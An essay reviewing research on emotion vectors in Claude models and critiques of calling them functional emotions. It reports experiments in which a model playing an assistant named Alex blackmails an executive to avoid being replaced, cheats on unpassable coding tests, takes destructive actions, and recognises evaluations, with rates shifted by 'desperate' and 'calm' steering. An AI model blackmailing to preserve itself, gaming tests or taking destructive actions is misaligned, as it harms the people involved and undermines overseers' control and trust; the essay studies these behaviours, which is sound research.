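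*Functional Emotion Without Character* applies similar standards to emotion vectors and argues that accuracy has no direct counterpart, because an emotion has no fact to be correct about. That may be true of emotions a model has, but it seems wrong for emotion inference, because the activation concerns someone else, and the writer who arranged the funeral either felt proud or didn't. The article also notes that researchers haven't systematically tested whether readings stay the same when they reword a text without changing its meaning.

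### Choosing between activities

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for effects beyond labelling in Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between each pair in both orders, making 4,032 questions. From its choices they calculated an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players, for each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

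They then asked how the model would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were on the words describing it. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at r = 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at r = −0.74. These correlations could simply mean that attractive activities have pleasant descriptions, so the researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations on the descriptions of half the activities, but not the rest. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

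On the usual Elo scale, an option 212 points ahead of another wins 77% of the time, and one 303 points behind wins 15%. Across the 35 vectors the researchers tried, the effect of steering with a vector correlated strongly with how well its readings had matched the original preferences (r = 0.85).

The vectors therefore influence choices as well as labels. But the researchers added large vectors, half the usual size of the activations, to the words describing the activity. This may have changed how the model interpreted the activity, which the researchers also examined. If the model now interprets "format data into tables" as something like blissful formatting, it may choose the activity because it seems more attractive, just as it would choose a better-paid one. A vector for a favourable but unemotional word, such as "profitable", would be a good comparison.

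Valence may also matter less in a later model. Peiris points to a similar analysis in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Across the models it compared, emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the probes were tracking heightened engagement rather than positive feeling.

### Desperation and blackmail

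In one experiment, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a company. Alex learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it, that an executive named Kyle is in charge of the change, and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised such tests so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
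|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Against "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Against "calm" | 66% |

These are large effects for vectors a tenth as strong as those in the preference experiment. The pleasantness of the emotion doesn't fully explain them, since steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, while steering against "nervous" made it more common. Weak "angry" steering increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten Kyle with. Strong steering against "calm" often had the same result, so the blackmail rate doesn't capture all the misconduct.

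The researchers also found that readings for "desperate" were higher on the versions of the prompt that led to more blackmail. This is weaker evidence because they compared only six versions and because the readings include Kyle's desperation. In the run they describe in detail, the vector rose sharply when Kyle begged a colleague to keep the affair private. A version in which Kyle is more frantic may produce more blackmail because it gives Alex more leverage.

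The same two vectors affected cheating on coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Raising the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1 increased the share of runs with cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one task that the researchers examined closely, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its writing. If the vector only raised the logits of desperate words, some of those words should have appeared.

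Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, more of it should have made the model visibly desperate, so the vector more likely represents having few options left than an emotion. This seems too strict, because people can stay composed while doing desperate things. But the experiment doesn't rule out Peiris's reading, since having few options left would be just as good a reason to cheat.

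### What the researchers conclude

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has functional emotions, but they say its representations of emotion concepts are only one of many causes of its blackmail and cheating.

The researchers don't address whether a model can have experiences. They expect the mechanism to differ from the human one, and they found no lasting emotional state. Human emotions involve a body and belong to one person, whereas Claude uses the same vectors for itself, the user and fictional characters.

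But they don't accept that the vectors are "just" part of simulating a character. The model works by playing the Assistant, so whatever drives the character's behaviour also drives the model's. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, who gets inside a character's head to play the part. The philosopher David Chalmers disagreed in a post that *The Method Actor That Isn’t* quotes: "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." An actor playing a desperate man has a mind apart from the role. If Chalmers is right, there may be no such actor behind the Assistant, and any emotions the Assistant has would be the system's own, though his remark doesn't settle whether it has any.

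### Do the vectors do what emotions do?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the word "functional". They question whether Claude's internal states do what emotions do, which in their view is to interpret a situation and then reorganise how a person deals with it. Their objection doesn't depend on the fact that Claude has no face or pulse and may have no feelings.

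Goldenberg and Gross grant that Claude interprets events to some extent, because it registers the emotional significance of a conversation somewhat as people do in appraisal. Human emotions are more flexible, however. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and in their view people construct an emotion anew each time. They cite a meta-analysis by Lindquist and colleagues, which combined hundreds of brain-imaging studies and found no regions consistently and specifically active for particular emotions. In later work by Satpute and colleagues, brain activity varied between people and between instances of the same emotion. A consistent fear vector therefore looks to them like a learned concept of fear, which a system could have without ever being afraid.

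Goldenberg and Gross's main objection concerns how emotions reorganise thought and behaviour. When people are afraid, their attention narrows to the threat, and they decide faster, remember emotional material better and prepare to flee. Anger prepares people for confrontation, and guilt for making amends. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes, which last long enough to shape a whole episode of behaviour, as part of the emotion itself.

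They find nothing like this in Claude. Every pass through the network has the same fixed structure, and the emotion vectors affect the output just as any other feature of the context does. (They also attribute the rise in blackmail to 72% to increasing "desperate" while suppressing "calm". In fact, the "desperate" vector did this alone.)

To persuade Goldenberg and Gross that a model has emotions, researchers would have to show that its emotion-like states produce sustained changes in attention, processing speed and types of response. The model wouldn't need a body. Goldenberg and Gross accept that a group of people can be collectively afraid, because the group's attention narrows and its decisions speed up.

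### Do human emotions have uniform signatures?

The argument from brain imaging relies on a contested view of emotion. Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett report in *What is An Emotion?* that scientists still disagree about how to define emotions and where to draw their boundaries. Adolphs defines emotions by their causes and effects. Barrett (2017) replies in *Functionalism cannot save the classical view of emotion* that this approach keeps the assumptions of the classical view, which Barrett rejects.

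Barrett's theory, which Goldenberg and Gross cite for the variability of emotions, doesn't fully support their contrast between a concept and an emotion. In this theory, the brain uses learned emotion concepts to construct emotions from bodily sensations and context, so a concept of fear would be one of the ingredients of fear. Claude would still lack the bodily sensations, but Goldenberg and Gross say that not having a body doesn't disqualify it.

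*Functional Emotion Without Character* also cites an experiment by Vinograd and colleagues (2024) that did find an organised pattern of activity in the hypothalamus. Stimulation along the pattern sustained an affective state, and when the researchers pushed activity off the pattern, the activity drifted back.

The comparison with Claude also has problems. The meta-analysis looked for brain regions, whereas an emotion vector is a pattern across thousands of numbers. The meta-analysis also combined results from many brains, while the vectors come from a single network.

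The vectors don't show that Claude represents every case of fear in the same way. Each one is an average over 1,200 stories, which can be computed however much the stories differ. For example, if fear of illness has the activation (4, 0) and fear of an intruder has (0, 4), after subtracting the average over all emotions, then equal numbers of both give a fear vector of (2, 2). Both kinds of story have a dot product of 8 with that vector, even though their activations are at right angles. The claim that Claude's fear is uniform is therefore no better established than the claim that human fear varies. To find out whether fear varies as much in Claude as it seems to in people, researchers would have to compare the individual stories.

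### Can an emotion vector redirect attention?

Goldenberg and Gross are right that a transformer performs the same operations for every token, but its attention can still change, because the model computes attention from its activations. Leaving out rescaling and word position, an attention head at a token with activation x gives each earlier token the score

s = (Wx) · k / √d

where W is a table of weights, k is the earlier token's key and d is the length of the key. The softmax function turns these scores into shares of attention. If a researcher adds an emotion vector v with strength β, each score changes by β(Wv) · k / √d, which can differ from token to token.

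Suppose that "intruder" and "curtains" start with equal attention scores, and adding the fear vector raises the score of "intruder" by 2 relative to "curtains". The head then gives "intruder" 7.4 times as much weight as "curtains". If a person's attention shifted this way, we would say it had narrowed to the threat.

Researchers can therefore measure whether emotion vectors do this, but the available measurements are only correlational. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) describes a classifier that identified the emotional tone of a text from a model's attention patterns, with 86% accuracy and an average F1 score of 0.75. Sarcastic texts had attention patterns very different from all the others. But texts with different tones also differ in their words and sentence structure, which affect attention too.

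Bollepally and colleagues' finding that emotion-related tokens attract extra attention has the same weakness. It also concerns a small share of the model's attention. While the model wrote its replies, only 5.8% went to the user's message, and about 80% went to the chat template and the marker at the start of the text.

A better experiment would add the fear vector while keeping the text the same, and measure whether attention shifts towards threatening words. It should also include two comparisons, a random vector and a vector for unemotional descriptions of danger, like those in a safety manual. If the fear vector shifted attention more than either of these, and the shift lasted over many tokens, that would be some of the evidence Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

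For a model, the analogue of decision speed is how long it reasons in writing before it acts. In the experiments with Mythos Preview that Peiris discusses, Anthropic's researchers steered the model with emotion vectors during tasks where it could take destructive actions. Positive vectors made these actions more common, and negative ones tended to make the model stop and reason. This looks like a change in processing, but the vector for "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect as the one for "paranoid". Peiris suggests that both put the model into a cautious, risk-aware context, an explanation that doesn't require emotion.

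In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested more widely whether emotion changes how well a model works. They steered Qwen3-8B with SAE features for valence, arousal and dominance while it solved problems, wrote, handled unsafe requests and planned tasks in several steps. They report that in some conditions stronger emotion helped only up to a point, and compare this to the finding that too much arousal impairs human performance.

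But adding enough of almost any direction disrupts a model. Performance would then peak in between and fall at both extremes even if the direction had nothing to do with arousal. Repeating the test with random directions of the same strength would show how much of the curve is left for emotion to explain.

### The meaning of "desperate"

Steering may also work through everything a word like "desperate" means. The tokens that the "desperate" vector promotes most include "urgent" and "bankrupt". In stories and news reports, desperate people often do drastic things, so a model that has learned to continue such texts will make a desperate character more likely to commit blackmail, just as it will make a hungry character more likely to eat. *Functional Emotion Without Character* argues more generally that steering a concept can change the output simply because the model uses that concept to predict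 text.

The article distinguishes the concept of fear from an agent's own fear. A model can represent fear and attribute it to a user or a character in a novel. One could test for this difference in the blackmail scenario by steering only on certain tokens. If adding the "desperate" vector to the emails about Kyle led to as much blackmail as adding it to Alex's reasoning, the vector would be affecting the mood of the whole story. If it increased blackmail only when added to Alex's reasoning, it would be closer to a state of the character who acts.

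Some evidence suggests that a model can recognise an emotion without adopting it. Bollepally and colleagues compared the activations for a model's replies with the directions for ten emotions. The user's emotion was the best match for 85% of the replies to grateful users, 10% of the replies to furious users, and none of the replies to devastated users. The model presumably answered the furious and devastated users with sympathy or calm.

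The neuroscientist Nicole Rust is more favourable to functional emotions in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*. Rust observes that people experience their memories, but we also speak of a laptop's memory without supposing that the laptop experiences anything. The word "emotion" could have a similar functional sense, although Rust would prefer a different word for it.

Rust's best example of a useful function comes from a coding session in which Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget. The "desperate" vector became active, and the model decided to be more efficient. Rust concludes that the activation guided this sensible decision. But Sofroniew and colleagues only observed the vector in this session and didn't steer with it. Running low on tokens may have caused both the activation and the decision. The blackmail and coding experiments are better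 evidence that the vector affects behavior, although there it made the model behave worse.

### Stakes and feelings

*Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that current models also lack stakes of their own. A robot with a low battery will stop working unless it acts. A language model can read that its battery is low, but the next sentence can contradict this, or the model can ignore it. In the blackmail scenario, the threat to Alex exists only in the emails. The article argues that some simple robots built to keep themselves running have better-grounded emotional states than any chatbot. For gratitude or shame, a system would also need a remembered past and a model of itself.

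None of this requires feelings, and the experiments on Claude don't test for them. Steering shows what a state causes, but a system that felt desperate and one that only behaved as if it did could respond to the vector in the same way.

Asking the model whether it has emotions doesn't help much either. Emotion vectors change Claude's statements about its own feelings just as they change its statements about anyone else's. Under restricted conditions, some models can correctly report a concept that researchers have injected into their activations, but this ability is unreliable and depends on the prompt. Even a correct report would only show that the model had detected the concept.
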